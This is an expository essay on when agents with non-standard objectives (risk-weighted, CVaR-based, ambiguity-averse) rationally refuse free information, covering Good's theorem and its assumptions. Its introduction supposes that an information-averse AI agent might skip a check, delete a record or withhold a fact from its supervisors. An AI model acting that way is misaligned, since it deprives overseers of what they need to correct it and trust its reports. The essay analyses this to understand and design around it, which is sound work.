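# When non-standard objectives make AI agents avoid or destroy information

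## Why free information never hurts an expected-utility maximizer

In standard decision theory, an agent such as a person, a firm or an AI system gives each possible event a probability and each outcome a utility (a number for how much it values that outcome). It then picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that such an agent never expects to lose by receiving free information before it chooses. Information is free if getting and processing it uses no resources and changes neither the options nor the value of any outcome.

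An agent may depart from the standard account by giving bad outcomes extra weight, lacking a single probability for an event, caring about what it believes, or having goals that change over time. Any such agent may sometimes prefer to stay ignorant, and an AI agent with that preference might skip a check, delete a record or keep a fact from its supervisors. Good's proof shows which assumption each of these agents violates.

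In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth describes a bettor who thinks horses A and B are equally likely to win tomorrow's race. The bettor can back A, back B or stay out. A winning bet pays one dollar, a losing bet costs two, and staying out pays nothing. Backing either horse now is worth ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −½ on average, so the bettor stays out and gets 0.

Now suppose the bettor can hear an accurate weather forecast for free before betting. Rain and sun are equally likely. A has a ¾ chance of winning in the rain, and B has a ¾ chance in the sun. After a forecast of rain, backing A is worth ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 2 = ¼. After a forecast of sun, backing B is worth the same. So listening to the forecast raises the bettor's expected winnings from zero to 25 cents.

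Generalizing this example requires a few definitions. States are the ways the world might be, described only in the respects that matter to the decision. In the example, these are which horse wins and what the weather is. An option yields a definite outcome in each state. The expected utility of an option is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities (the example counts each dollar as one unit of utility). Conditionalization means that, after learning E, an agent replaces its probability for each X with its old probability for X given E, which is p(X and E) divided by p(E). The bettor who hears "rain" and raises the probability that horse A wins from ½ to ¾ has conditionalized.

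The value of information is the agent's expected utility if it learns before choosing, minus its expected utility if it chooses at once, with both calculated before it learns anything. In the race it is ¼ − 0 = ¼. *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility* (2025) still uses this definition, comparing the expected utility of a decision-maker who receives the information with that of one who has only the prior belief.

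The qualifier "judged before it learns" matters because true information can still mislead. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 whatever the weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so this person stays in. Suppose it is windy, and they learn only that it is not raining. Going out now averages 10, so they go out and get 6, when they would have got 8 by staying in. Finding out whether it was raining was still a good idea beforehand, because it leads to 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 8 in rain, an average of about 9.3, compared with 8 for staying in.

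### The theorem and its proof

Write *a* for an option, *E* for a possible finding and *EU* for expected utility. Exactly one of the possible findings is true. Good's theorem is the inequality

$$\sum_E p(E)\,\max_a EU(a \mid E)\;\ \ge\ \;\max_a EU(a).$$

The left side is the value of learning first and then picking whatever looks best. The right side is the value of picking now.

The proof takes a few lines. Let *a\** be the option the agent would choose without looking. After any finding *E*, the agent picks the best option by its new probabilities, and *a\** is still on the menu, so

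$$\max_a EU(a \mid E)\ \ge\ EU(a^* \mid E).$$

When we multiply both sides by p(E) and sum over all findings, the left side becomes the left side of the theorem. The right side becomes the average of *a\**'s expected value over the findings, which equals its expected value before the agent learns anything. The inequality is strict whenever the agent assigns positive probability to a finding after which *a\** would no longer be best.

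An agent that looks can still do whatever it would have done without looking. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy. A government could impose one tax regime on a whole country, or it could choose the regime that works best in each region. The tailored scheme does at least as well in every region, so it does at least as well in total. Similarly, an agent that looks can choose the act that works best given each possible finding.

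The proof can also be drawn as a graph, as Skyrms does for a general case in *The Value of Knowledge*. In the horse race, if q is the probability that A wins, backing A is worth 3q − 2, backing B is worth 1 − 3q, and staying out is worth 0. Plotted against q, the value of the best option is flat at 0 between q = ⅓ and q = ⅔ and rises on either side. The forecast moves the bettor from q = ½, where the best option is worth 0, to either ¼ or ¾, where it is worth ¼. A curve made by taking the highest of several straight lines never bends downward, so the average of two points on it can't lie below the curve. A vaguer forecast that moved q only to 0.4 or 0.6 would be worth nothing here, because both points are on the flat part of the curve and the bettor would stay out either way.

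Free information can help even when its source is unreliable. In another of Ahmed and Salow's examples, a bet on the racehorse Red Rum wins or loses one dollar, and a tipster offers a free forecast. Suppose the horse wins 30% of the time when the tipster predicts a win and 60% of the time when he predicts a loss, and he makes each prediction equally often. Without the tip, the chance of a win is 45% and the best choice is not to bet. With it, the bettor bets on the horse only when the tipster predicts a loss, for an average gain of 10 cents. The bettor learns only what the tipster predicted, but that is useful as long as the bettor has a view about how such predictions turn out.

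Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised in 1957, according to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024). If a probability is just a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, then a probability based on little evidence is as correct as one based on a lot, so why prefer to act on the second? Others had already given versions of Good's answer. Frank Ramsey sketched one in an unpublished note in the 1920s, Janina Hosiasson published one in 1931, David Blackwell proved a more general result in 1951, and Leonard Savage included a proof in his 1954 book on the foundations of statistics. More recently, *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) derives Good's result for an agent acting over many steps, as a simple case of Blackwell's theorem.

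The result extends beyond the horse race example in two ways. Hosiasson's argument, in Pettigrew's reconstruction, also covers comparisons between sources. If one source settles everything another settles and more, at the same cost, the agent never expects to do worse with the fuller one. The theorem also holds when the agent doesn't know in advance which decision it will face, provided it also updates on the fact that it faces this decision and not some other.

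### What the proof assumes

Good's algebra is valid, so anyone who finds a counterexample has found a false premise. There are six premises to watch.

- The agent maximizes expected utility. An agent with a different rule may refuse free information, and Peter Wakker showed in 1988 that such refusals follow from breaking the independence axiom (if one option is better than another, it stays better when one mixes both in the same proportion with a third).
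- The agent is certain that it will conditionalize. An agent that suspects it will misread the evidence may do better without it, even if it would in fact have read the evidence correctly.
- The agent's preferences stay the same. If learning something would change what the agent wants, its present self may have reason to block the lesson.
- The evidence reveals exactly what it is. Otherwise true evidence can push the agent toward a bad bet whatever the truth turns out to be.
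- The states do not depend on the choice, including the choice to look. Otherwise looking can spoil the very thing the agent hopes to learn about, or can itself be bad news.
- No one else reacts. Other people may behave differently once they know what the agent has learned, and London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, credit Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that this can leave people worse off.

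The premise about evidence revealing itself is easy to overlook, and Pettigrew illustrates it with a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Someone who knows the colour will answer "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. The agent can take a gamble that wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. Before the agent asks, the gamble's expected value is (3 − 2 − 2)/3 = −⅓, so the agent declines. After either answer, taken at face value, teal has probability ½ and the expected value is +½. An agent that asks will therefore always take a gamble it currently values at −⅓, so it would do better not to ask, even though every answer is true.

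The problem disappears if the agent considers which answer it got as well as what the answer means. It hears "teal or ochre" only when the handkerchief is ochre, so an agent that knows the rule would decline the gamble after that answer and accept it after the other. Asking would then be worth +⅓.

Ahmed and Salow suggest that an agent may not always be able to make that correction. Their example is an unmarked clock with one hand and sixty possible positions, which an observer can read only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, the observer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54, two of which are even. If it is at 52, two of the three possible positions are odd. The observer is offered a bet on "odd" and a bet on "even", each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar. Without looking, the observer would buy neither, but after looking, they buy the losing one every time. One can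 object that people always know what their evidence is, or that a glance would leave most of the observer's confidence on the true position, which would make looking worthwhile after all. Ahmed and Salow reply that the first objection is far from obvious, and that a platitude about looking before leaping shouldn't depend on it. That seems right, though it makes the clock a much less settled counterexample than the handkerchief.

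Skyrms gives two examples, one comic and one serious, in which the premise about states fails. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and he checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The serious example is a variant of Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box if she expected the chooser to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the chooser to also take a transparent box holding a thousand. Evidential decision theory rates an option by how things probably stand given that the agent chooses it, so it favours taking only the opaque box, because that choice is good evidence that the million is there. Suppose the agent is offered a free look inside the opaque box and told that the predictor is just as accurate about people who look. Whatever the agent sees, it will then want both boxes, and taking both is evidence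 that the million is not there. If the predictor is right 60% of the time, the expected value is 600,000 dollars without looking and 401,000 with looking, so the evidential agent declines to look. An agent that counts only what its choice causes takes both boxes either way, so looking makes no difference to it.

Philosophers disagree about whether a decision theory is worse for recommending that an agent refuse free information. Some think it is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists such refusals among the standard worries about theories that drop the independence axiom. Neth objects that expected utility theory also recommends refusal when an agent doubts that it will conditionalize. This objection works against anyone who thinks that refusing is always irrational. It does less to show that the theories are equally open to this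 worry, because agents in Neth's cases refuse out of distrust of their later reasoning, while agents with other decision rules can refuse even when they trust theirs completely.

### Choosing over time

To judge how much a piece of information is worth, an agent has to predict what it will choose after learning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* distinguishes three approaches to choices that unfold over time. A naive agent starts whichever plan looks best now, without considering whether it will later want to finish it. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will later prefer and takes that into account when choosing now. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out even if it later prefers to do something else.

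The stock example is Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and still sail home. A naive Ulysses sails past unbound, expecting to keep going, and stays on the island for good. A sophisticated Ulysses knows the song will make him want to stay, so he has the crew tie him to the mast. Defenders of resolute choice usually have a different case in mind, where the agent's own way of weighing risk turns it against its earlier plan.

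For an agent that satisfies Good's premises, the three approaches lead to the same choices. The agent's best advance plan is to pick, for each possible finding, the option with the highest expected utility given that finding, and it will still want to follow that plan when the finding arrives. If an agent's later preferences can conflict with its plan, the approaches can lead to different choices, and a sophisticated agent can have a reason to keep information from its later self.

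### What counts as information aversion

Information aversion is a strict preference for not receiving free information. A good deal of behaviour looks like it and has a duller explanation.

An agent may decline information because getting it takes money, time or computation, or keeps the agent from doing something else. The forecast in the horse race is worth 25 cents, so a bettor who declines to pay 30 cents for it is following expected utility theory. Pettigrew accounts for direct costs by subtracting them from the value of the information.

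An agent may also ignore data that couldn't change its choice. The bettor loses nothing by ignoring a forecast that would leave both horses below a ⅔ chance, because neither bet would be worth taking. Under Good's theorem, the agent may look at the data in such a case but doesn't have to.

An agent may also never open a file because it doesn't know the file exists, which shows no preference about what is in it. To detect aversion, an observer would have to offer the agent free information that could change its choice, and check that the agent noticed the offer. The clearest evidence would be the agent then giving up something it values to have the offer withdrawn.

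## Risk-weighted agents and the refusal of free evidence

Good's proof covers agents that rank options by their average utility. Many people don't choose that way, and the best-known evidence is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow 2019) gives a version with modest prizes. In it, the agent holds one of 100 equally likely lottery tickets and doesn't know its number.

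| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| C | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,000 | $0 |

Offered a choice between A and B, many people take A because it pays for certain. Offered C or D, many take D because neither option is safe and D has the bigger prize. Pettigrew notes that Allais thought it rational to make both choices.

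An expected-utility maximizer can't prefer A to B and also D to C, however it values money. A and B pay the same on tickets 12–100, as do C and D, so only tickets 1–11 can affect either choice. On those tickets, C is identical to A and D is identical to B. The same result follows from the independence axiom. Mixing $1,000 for certain and a 10/11 chance of $2,000 each with an 89% chance of $1,000 gives A and B, and mixing them each with an 89% chance of nothing gives C and D. The axiom requires the same ranking in both cases.

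Suppose someone offers to tell the agent, for free, whether its ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, the choice makes no difference. If it is, the agent must choose between a certain $1,000 and a 10/11 chance of $2,000 in either problem, and whichever it takes, it reverses one of its original choices. If it would take the 10/11 chance, then when it is choosing between A and B, listening gives it B's payoffs and not listening gives it A's. It prefers A, so it won't listen. If it would take the certain $1,000, it will refuse to listen when choosing between C and D, for the same reason.

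### Wakker's argument

Wakker's *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (1988) shows that the same thing happens with any violation of independence. Wakker assumes that the agent can compare any two lotteries, its preferences are transitive, and a small enough chance of something bad never overturns a preference.

1. The agent prefers lottery Y to lottery X. But it violates independence, so it prefers "X if event M happens, otherwise Z" to "Y if M happens, otherwise Z". Call these the X-mixture and the Y-mixture.
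2. Before it chooses between the mixtures, the agent can find out for free whether M happened.
3. If it finds out that M happened, it is simply choosing between X and Y, and it takes Y. If M didn't happen, it gets Z regardless. So finding out yields exactly what the Y-mixture yields.
4. If it doesn't find out, it picks the X-mixture.
5. It prefers the X-mixture, so it strictly prefers not to find out.

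The argument applies to sophisticated agents. Together with Good's theorem, it implies that, under Wakker's assumptions, an agent never declines free information if and only if it maximizes expected utility.

The argument has a small gap because it assumes that both of the clashing preferences are strict. Wakker thought that the case where one of them is an indifference would work out the same way, but Ye points out in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that it doesn't always. If the agent strictly prefers Y to X but is indifferent between the two mixtures, the argument shows only that it is indifferent about finding out. To show that the agent refuses to find out, one must also assume that improving any possible outcome of an option makes the option better. At least one rule that engineers use violates this condition.

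Wakker answers three objections. The first is that news can do more than change probabilities. For instance, it can frighten the agent or give it unwanted responsibility. He stipulates that free information has no such effects, and says that anyone who cares about fear or responsibility should include them in the outcomes.

A referee suggested that the argument relies on an unstated assumption of dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to approve in advance of the choices it will later make. If so, the argument would fail, because dynamic consistency is more or less equivalent to independence. Wakker replies that the agent only has to foresee that it will take Y. It may wish it could bind itself to take X, but in his set-up it has no way to do so. This reply seems right, and it shows that the refusal depends heavily on the agent's inability to bind itself.

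The last objection is that people might like information because it leaves them with an easier problem, in which case its appeal has nothing to do with independence. Wakker rules this out by assuming that the agent neither likes nor dislikes solving problems. He concedes that these assumptions can make the argument look circular, since one could explain away any violation of independence by saying that the information wasn't free. He suggests that readers may prefer to read the paper as a proposal about how to set up decision theory.

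### Is the refusal unreasonable?

Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, accepts the argument but limits its scope. In Wakker's set-up, a single event settles both mixtures. If two separate coins settle them instead, and Z is better than both X and Y, an agent that learns how both coins landed can take whichever mixture came up Z. It then gets Z three times in four, rather than half the time with either mixture alone. Such an agent may well want to learn the results even though its preferences violate independence. Wakker agreed that he had meant to show only that an agent that violates independence will refuse information in some choice. So an observer who sees an agent accept information in a few ordinary cases can infer little about whether it would refuse in others.

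Sobel also thought that the result challenges people with Allais preferences, but that anyone who finds those preferences reasonable should re-examine the arguments that refusing free information is never reasonable. The agent in the ticket example refuses information because it prefers A to B. If A's safety is a good reason to choose it over B, it is also a good reason to avoid a message that would lead the agent to swap A for B.

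The refusal therefore can't count as independent evidence against the preference, but it does show something odd that the preference alone doesn't. The agent doesn't want its later self to choose, even though it expects that self to have the same tastes and better information. An expected-utility maximizer is never in this position. In Wakker's choice it would take the Y-mixture with or without the news, so it would pay nothing to avoid the information and, as David Kelsey observed in the same set of commentaries, nothing to get it.

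### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory on which Allais preferences can be rational. List an option's possible utilities from worst to best, u₁ to uₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting at least uᵢ. The option's risk-weighted expected utility is

$$REU = u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r(P_i)\,(u_i - u_{i-1}).$$

The agent evaluates a gamble by starting with the value of the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that improvement. The risk function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is less than p for probabilities between 0 and 1, improvements count for less and the worst outcome counts for more. With r(p) = p², a coin flip for $10 or nothing scores ¼ × 10 = 2.5, so the agent would much rather have a certain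 $5, even if every dollar is worth the same to it.

Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, notes that this rule is formally the same as the "anticipated utility" that John Quiggin proposed in 1982 to describe how people behave. Buchak offers it as an account of how people may rationally behave. She also requires r to be strictly increasing, so that improving any possible outcome always improves the option.

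With r(p) = p² and one unit of utility per $1,000, A scores 1 and B scores 0.9901, while C scores 0.0121 and D scores 0.02. The agent therefore prefers A to B and D to C, which are the Allais preferences. If it learns that its ticket is one of the first eleven, it scores B at about 1.65 and A still at 1, so it switches to B. Beforehand, it would therefore pay up to $9.90 to avoid learning whether its ticket is one of the first eleven.

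Ye gives a cleaner example with the same risk function. There are three states, and the agent chooses between two lotteries.

| Lottery | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (probability 1/3) | State 3 (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| L2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |

Before the agent learns anything, the scores are

$$REU(L1) = 0 + \left(\tfrac12\right)^2\!\cdot 1 + \left(\tfrac16\right)^2\!\cdot 1 = \tfrac{10}{36},$$

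$$REU(L2) = -1 + \left(\tfrac56\right)^2\!\cdot 1 + \left(\tfrac13\right)^2\!\cdot 4 = \tfrac{5}{36}.$$

So it picks L1. Now it can find out for free whether state 3 holds. If state 3 holds, both lotteries pay 0. If it doesn't, states 1 and 2 have probabilities ⅓ and ⅔, and the scores become

$$REU(L1) = 1 + \left(\tfrac13\right)^2\!\cdot 1 = \tfrac{10}{9}, \qquad REU(L2) = -1 + \left(\tfrac23\right)^2\!\cdot 5 = \tfrac{11}{9}.$$

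After finding out, the agent would switch to L2, so it would get L2's payoffs in every state. It currently scores those payoffs at 5/36. If it doesn't find out, it gets L1's payoffs, which it scores at 10/36. Subtracting a fixed amount from every outcome lowers the score by that amount, so the agent would give up as much as 5/36 of a unit of utility to stay ignorant.

The switch happens because the agent squares probabilities. Excluding state 3 doubles the chance of winning 4 with L2, from 1/3 to 2/3, but quadruples the weight on that chance, from 1/9 to 4/9. An expected-utility maximizer would choose L2 from the start, since L2 averages 7/6 and L1 averages 2/3. It would still choose L2 after learning that state 3 is excluded.

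### Misleading evidence

Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, explains such refusals by the risk of misleading evidence. Evidence is misleading in the practical sense if it gives the agent reason to do something that turns out worse than what it would otherwise have done. In Ye's example, learning that state 3 doesn't hold leads the agent to switch from L1 to L2. The agent gains 3 from the switch in state 2 but loses 3 in state 1, where the evidence is therefore misleading.

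State 2 is twice as likely as state 1, so on average the switch gains half a unit. An expected-utility maximizer considers only the average, and Good's theorem guarantees that for such an agent the gains always make up for the losses. The risk-weighted agent also considers where the losses fall in the ranking of outcomes. Here they lower the worst outcome from 0 to −1, and the possible gain doesn't make up for this.

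The diagnosis suggests that evidence which can't mislead should be safe, and *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory* (Schlee, 1991) proves something close to that. Schlee had noted in 1990 that an agent following Quiggin's rule never refuses perfect information, which settles everything that bears on the outcome. The 1991 paper extends this to any agent whose preferences are continuous, depend only on the probabilities of outcomes, and respect dominance (an option at least as good in every state is at least as good overall).

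An agent with perfect information picks the best available outcome in each state, so it does at least as well in every state as it would with any option chosen in advance. If it respects dominance, it therefore can't prefer to choose in advance. Conversely, suppose an agent violates dominance by preferring an option that is at least as bad as another in every state. If it has to choose between the two, perfect information would always lead it to the better one, so it would rather not have the information.

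In Ye's example, an agent that learns the exact state gets 2, 4 or 0, which has a risk-weighted score of 26/36, compared with 10/36 for not looking. So the agent would give up more than three times as much to get a report of the exact state as it would to avoid a report of only whether state 3 holds. A risk-weighted agent might turn down a one-line summary but accept the complete log. This is limited reassurance, because a real agent seldom gets to learn everything that matters to its choice.

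Schlee assumes that an agent's later preferences ignore the risks it has already passed through. The economist Mark Machina had questioned this assumption in 1989. He argued that an agent whose preferences take those risks into account can violate independence and still never refuse free information. Ye likewise defends the value of evidence for agents that are certain to follow the plan that looks best in advance.

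### When the agent only wants accurate beliefs

Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that a cautious agent would sometimes refuse free evidence even if it cared only about the accuracy of its beliefs. This challenges Buchak's suggestion that refusing evidence could make practical sense and still be a mistake by the standards of good inquiry.

Campbell-Moore and Salow give an example in which an agent assigns a claim X a probability of 0.65 and can find out for free whether E is true. The agent thinks E is equally likely to be true or false, and will move to 0.7 if E is true and to 0.6 if E is false. Judging whether looking is worthwhile requires a measure of accuracy. The usual measure penalizes an agent by the squared distance between its probability for X and the truth (1 if X is true, 0 if X is false). But under this measure, an agent with r(p) = p² would judge some other probability to be a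 better bet for accuracy than its own. Campbell-Moore and Salow avoid this by dividing the squared distance by the larger of the two probabilities the agent gives to X and to not-X.

With that measure, staying at 0.65 scores −0.65 if X is false and about −0.19 if X is true, for a risk-weighted total of −0.455. Looking has four possible results:

| What happens | Probability | Accuracy after looking |
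|---|---|---|
| X is false and E is true | 0.15 | −0.70 |
| X is false and E is false | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| X is true and E is false | 0.30 | −0.27 |
| X is true and E is true | 0.35 | −0.13 |

The risk-weighted score for looking is −0.470, so the agent prefers not to look. Much as before, the evidence in the first row pushes the agent toward a false claim, which makes the worst case worse, and the agent gives the worst case extra weight.

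For any smooth risk function with r(p) < p for p between 0 and 1, Campbell-Moore and Salow prove that there is a case in which the agent should avoid the evidence under every accuracy measure that meets their conditions. The main condition is that, under the measure, the agent must rate its own probability as the best available. Graham Oddie had proved in 1997 that, for agents that take plain averages, looking at relevant evidence always has higher expected accuracy than not looking.

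A risk-weighted agent making a practical decision refuses free evidence only if the evidence is strong enough to change the agent's choice but too weak to remove most of the risk. When its goal is accuracy, the agent can refuse even weak evidence, because any relevant evidence changes its probabilities. It does so whenever the two possible new probabilities are close enough to the old one and the old one isn't ½.

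The weakest point is probably the requirement that the accuracy measure fit the agent's attitude to risk. Buchak's theory is appealing partly because it separates an agent's attitude to risk from what the agent values, and Campbell-Moore and Salow acknowledge that tying the two together undercuts this. They leave open whether their result counts against risk-weighting or in favour of sometimes avoiding evidence.

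### Conditional value at risk

In risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards while trying to avoid very bad results. This approach often uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average outcome across a given fraction of the worst cases, such as the worst half or the worst 5%.

The worst-half version of CVaR is Buchak's formula with r(p) = 0 up to p = ½ and r(p) = 2p − 1 above that. Buchak requires r to be strictly increasing, which rules out this r because it is flat up to p = ½. An agent that uses CVaR gives no weight to improvements outside the worst share of outcomes.

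This example uses L1 and L2 again, but raises L2's prize in state 2 from 4 to 6, because with a prize of 4 the agent would stay with L1 after the news. L1's worst half is state 3, where it pays 0, so its score is 0. L2's worst half consists of a 1/6 chance of −1 and a 1/3 chance of 0, for a mean of −1/3, so the agent picks L1.

If the agent learns that state 3 doesn't hold, L1's worst half pays 1. L2's worst half is now a 1/3 chance of −1 and a 1/6 chance of 6, for a mean of 4/3, so the agent switches to L2. Before it looks, it therefore scores looking at −1/3 and not looking at 0, and it would give up to 1/3 of a unit to avoid the information.

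If the agent could learn the exact state, it would win 2, 6 or 0. The worst half of its outcomes would still be state 3, so its score would be 0, the same as for L1. The agent doesn't refuse the information, as Schlee's result requires, but it has no reason to seek it, even though learning the state would raise its average winnings from 2/3 to 7/3.

### Time inconsistency in learning systems

Reinforcement learning researchers call this reversal time inconsistency. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) presents it as a less familiar form of inconsistency than the one caused by impatience. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, describe it as a mismatch between the best policies from different starting states. There are several ways to build a CVaR agent, and the resulting agents respond differently to the news about state 3.

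The simplest approach is to reapply the worst-half rule at every step. Moghimi and Ku warn that the resulting policy may not be optimal for either the whole episode or any consistent step-by-step objective. In the example, such a system looks and then switches to L2, carrying out a plan it scored at −1/3 when it started. If it also predicted that it would switch, it would refuse to look.

A second approach, in effect a form of resolute choice, scores whole episodes from the start. The agent picks a threshold at the outset and keeps it, tracks the reward it has collected, and tries to avoid falling short of the threshold. Here the threshold is 0. After the news, L2 might fall short by 1 and L1 can't, so the agent stays with L1 and the news does it no harm.

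An agent like this seems to keep changing its attitude to risk when viewed from later steps. Moghimi and Ku trained one to trade an asset so as to maximize the average of the worst half of its outcomes. In a sample run, the fixed threshold corresponded to the worst 17% of the outcomes still possible after one step, then 36%, then 8%, and 82% by the eighth step. An observer who saw only one step could easily misjudge how cautious the agent was.

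Such policies are hard to compute by tracking only the current risk level. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) showed that a popular method of this kind, which breaks CVaR into CVaRs at later steps, works for evaluating a fixed policy but can fail to find the best one, however finely the risk levels are divided. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives an example in which agents that start out optimizing for the worst 25%, 50% and 75% of outcomes all reach the same state with the same current risk level, but each needs to take a different action there. No policy that depends only on the state and the current risk level can be best for all three.

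The third approach nests the measure, so the agent takes the CVaR of the CVaRs it will assign after its next observation. This makes its earlier and later evaluations consistent, but it can still be averse to information. Suppose a gamble pays 1 unless two fair coins both land tails, and the agent averages over the worst half of outcomes. If it learns nothing until both coins have landed, the worst half is a ¼ chance of 0 and a ¼ chance of 1, which averages ½. Now suppose the agent will see the first coin before the second lands. After heads the gamble is worth 1, and after tails it is worth 0, because the worst half is then a second tails. Each value has a ½ chance, so the worst half of the two is 0. Seeing the first coin therefore lowers the score from ½ to 0, even though the agent has no decision to make.

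This is relevant to planners for settings where the agent can't see the full state of the world. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) presents a planner that scores an action by its immediate cost plus the CVaR of the values of the beliefs the agent might hold next. Such a planner can prefer an action that reveals less, by the same arithmetic as in the example of the two coins, because an informative observation might be bad news.

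Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, object to both whole-episode and nested measures for agents that have to keep learning indefinitely, and propose a new class of measures instead. A whole-episode measure either needs unlimited memory or ignores everything after a fixed date. They argue that nested measures stop new observations from changing how risky one option looks compared with another. This second objection seems too strong. They count an agent as time-inconsistent if new information can change its mind about relative risk. The bettor in the horse race would fail this test because it changes its ranking of the bets when it hears the forecast, yet ordinary expected value is time-consistent by their own formal definition.

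*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) shows that a pure CVaR objective can also produce ties. Once an agent has collected enough reward to be safe from any shortfall, every action that keeps it safe can look equally good, which slows learning. The paper suggests adding a little weight on the average outcome. This breaks the ties, but the agent may still refuse free evidence. With L1 and L2, an agent that mixes the average with the worst-half mean still refuses to look as long as the average gets less than 2/9 of the weight.

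An agent may also fail to explore because the evidence isn't free. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* simulates a CVaR learner that chooses repeatedly between two options, one of which stops giving rewards after the seventh trial. The more risk-averse the learner is, the longer it sticks with that option, because it is less certain about the other. Trying the other option would be informative, but it would also mean taking a gamble.

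A designer who wants a cautious agent that doesn't avoid information can use the entropic risk measure, which ranks options by the average of an exponential function of the outcome. This is a form of expected utility, so Good's theorem applies. Moghimi and Ku cite a theorem that, among convex risk measures that depend only on the probabilities of outcomes, only the entropic measure gives the same score whether the agent evaluates a gamble all at once or in stages. At its extremes, the measure becomes the plain average or the single worst outcome. An agent that looks only at the worst outcome never refuses free information either, since learning can only remove possibilities it has to consider. Between those extremes, however, multiplying all the stakes by ten can change which option an entropic agent prefers, and Moghimi and Ku consider the measure unsuitable where that matters.

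## Ambiguity-averse agents and evidence that widens uncertainty

Risk-weighted agents have a probability for every event, though they use those probabilities in an unusual way. An agent that knows very little may have no probability for some events. The economist Daniel Ellsberg gave the classic example in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are black and the other 60 are red or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball, and each of four bets pays $10 if the ball is a colour that bet covers.

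| The bet pays $10 if the ball is | Chance of winning | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| black | 1/3 | $3.33 |
| red | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| black or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $3.33 |
| red or yellow | 2/3 | $6.67 |

Many people would rather bet on black than on red, but would also rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". No single set of probabilities supports both choices. The first choice makes sense only if black is more likely than red. Yellow wins in both of the two-color bets, so the second choice makes sense only if red is more likely than black.

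These people are ambiguity-averse, meaning they prefer bets with known probabilities to bets with unknown ones. Crooked Timber's *Daniel Ellsberg has died* quotes Ellsberg's description of ambiguity as "a quality depending on the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of information". Later writers mostly use the word for cases with no well-defined probabilities.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the most popular model of such choices in 1989. The agent has a set C of probability functions that it takes seriously, and it judges each option by its lowest expected utility over that set:

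$$V(a)=\min_{p\in C} EU_p(a).$$

For Ellsberg's urn, C contains every probability function that gives black 1/3 and red anything from 0 to 2/3. The last column of the table lists the resulting values, counting each dollar as one unit of utility, and they match the choices people make. Theorists usually assume that when a maxmin agent learns something, it conditionalizes every function in the set.

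### How a free signal can widen uncertainty

Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin and covered it. A maxmin agent can take a bet that pays 0.6 on heads and loses 0.4 on tails. It would take the bet, which has an expected value of ½ × 0.6 − ½ × 0.4 = 0.1. Someone has also drawn a ball from an urn of green and white balls, and the agent has no idea of the mix, so its probabilities for green run from 0 to 1. Before betting, the agent can learn for free whether the coin and the ball match, meaning heads with green or tails with white.

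Let g be the probability of green. The coin and the ball don't affect each other, so heads with green has probability g/2 and tails with white has probability (1 − g)/2. These add up to ½ whatever g is, and therefore

$$P(\text{heads}\mid\text{match})=\frac{g/2}{1/2}=g,\qquad P(\text{heads}\mid\text{no match})=1-g.$$

Since g could be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of heads after either message, h, could be too. The bet is worth 0.6h − 0.4(1 − h) = h − 0.4, which now ranges from −0.4 to 0.6. The agent goes by the lowest value, so it declines the bet and gets 0. It can foresee this before hearing the message, so it would pay up to 0.1 not to hear it.

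Philosophers and statisticians call this dilation. A finding dilates an agent's probability for an event if the range of probabilities gets wider whichever way the finding turns out. In this example, a match would be good evidence about the coin if the agent knew the mix in the urn, but without knowing the mix, it can't tell whether a match favours heads or tails. The agent also has a reason to avoid the message only if it is uncertain enough about the mix. If it were sure that g lay between 0.45 and 0.55, the bet would still be worth at least 0.05 after either message, so the agent would take the bet and have no reason to avoid the message.

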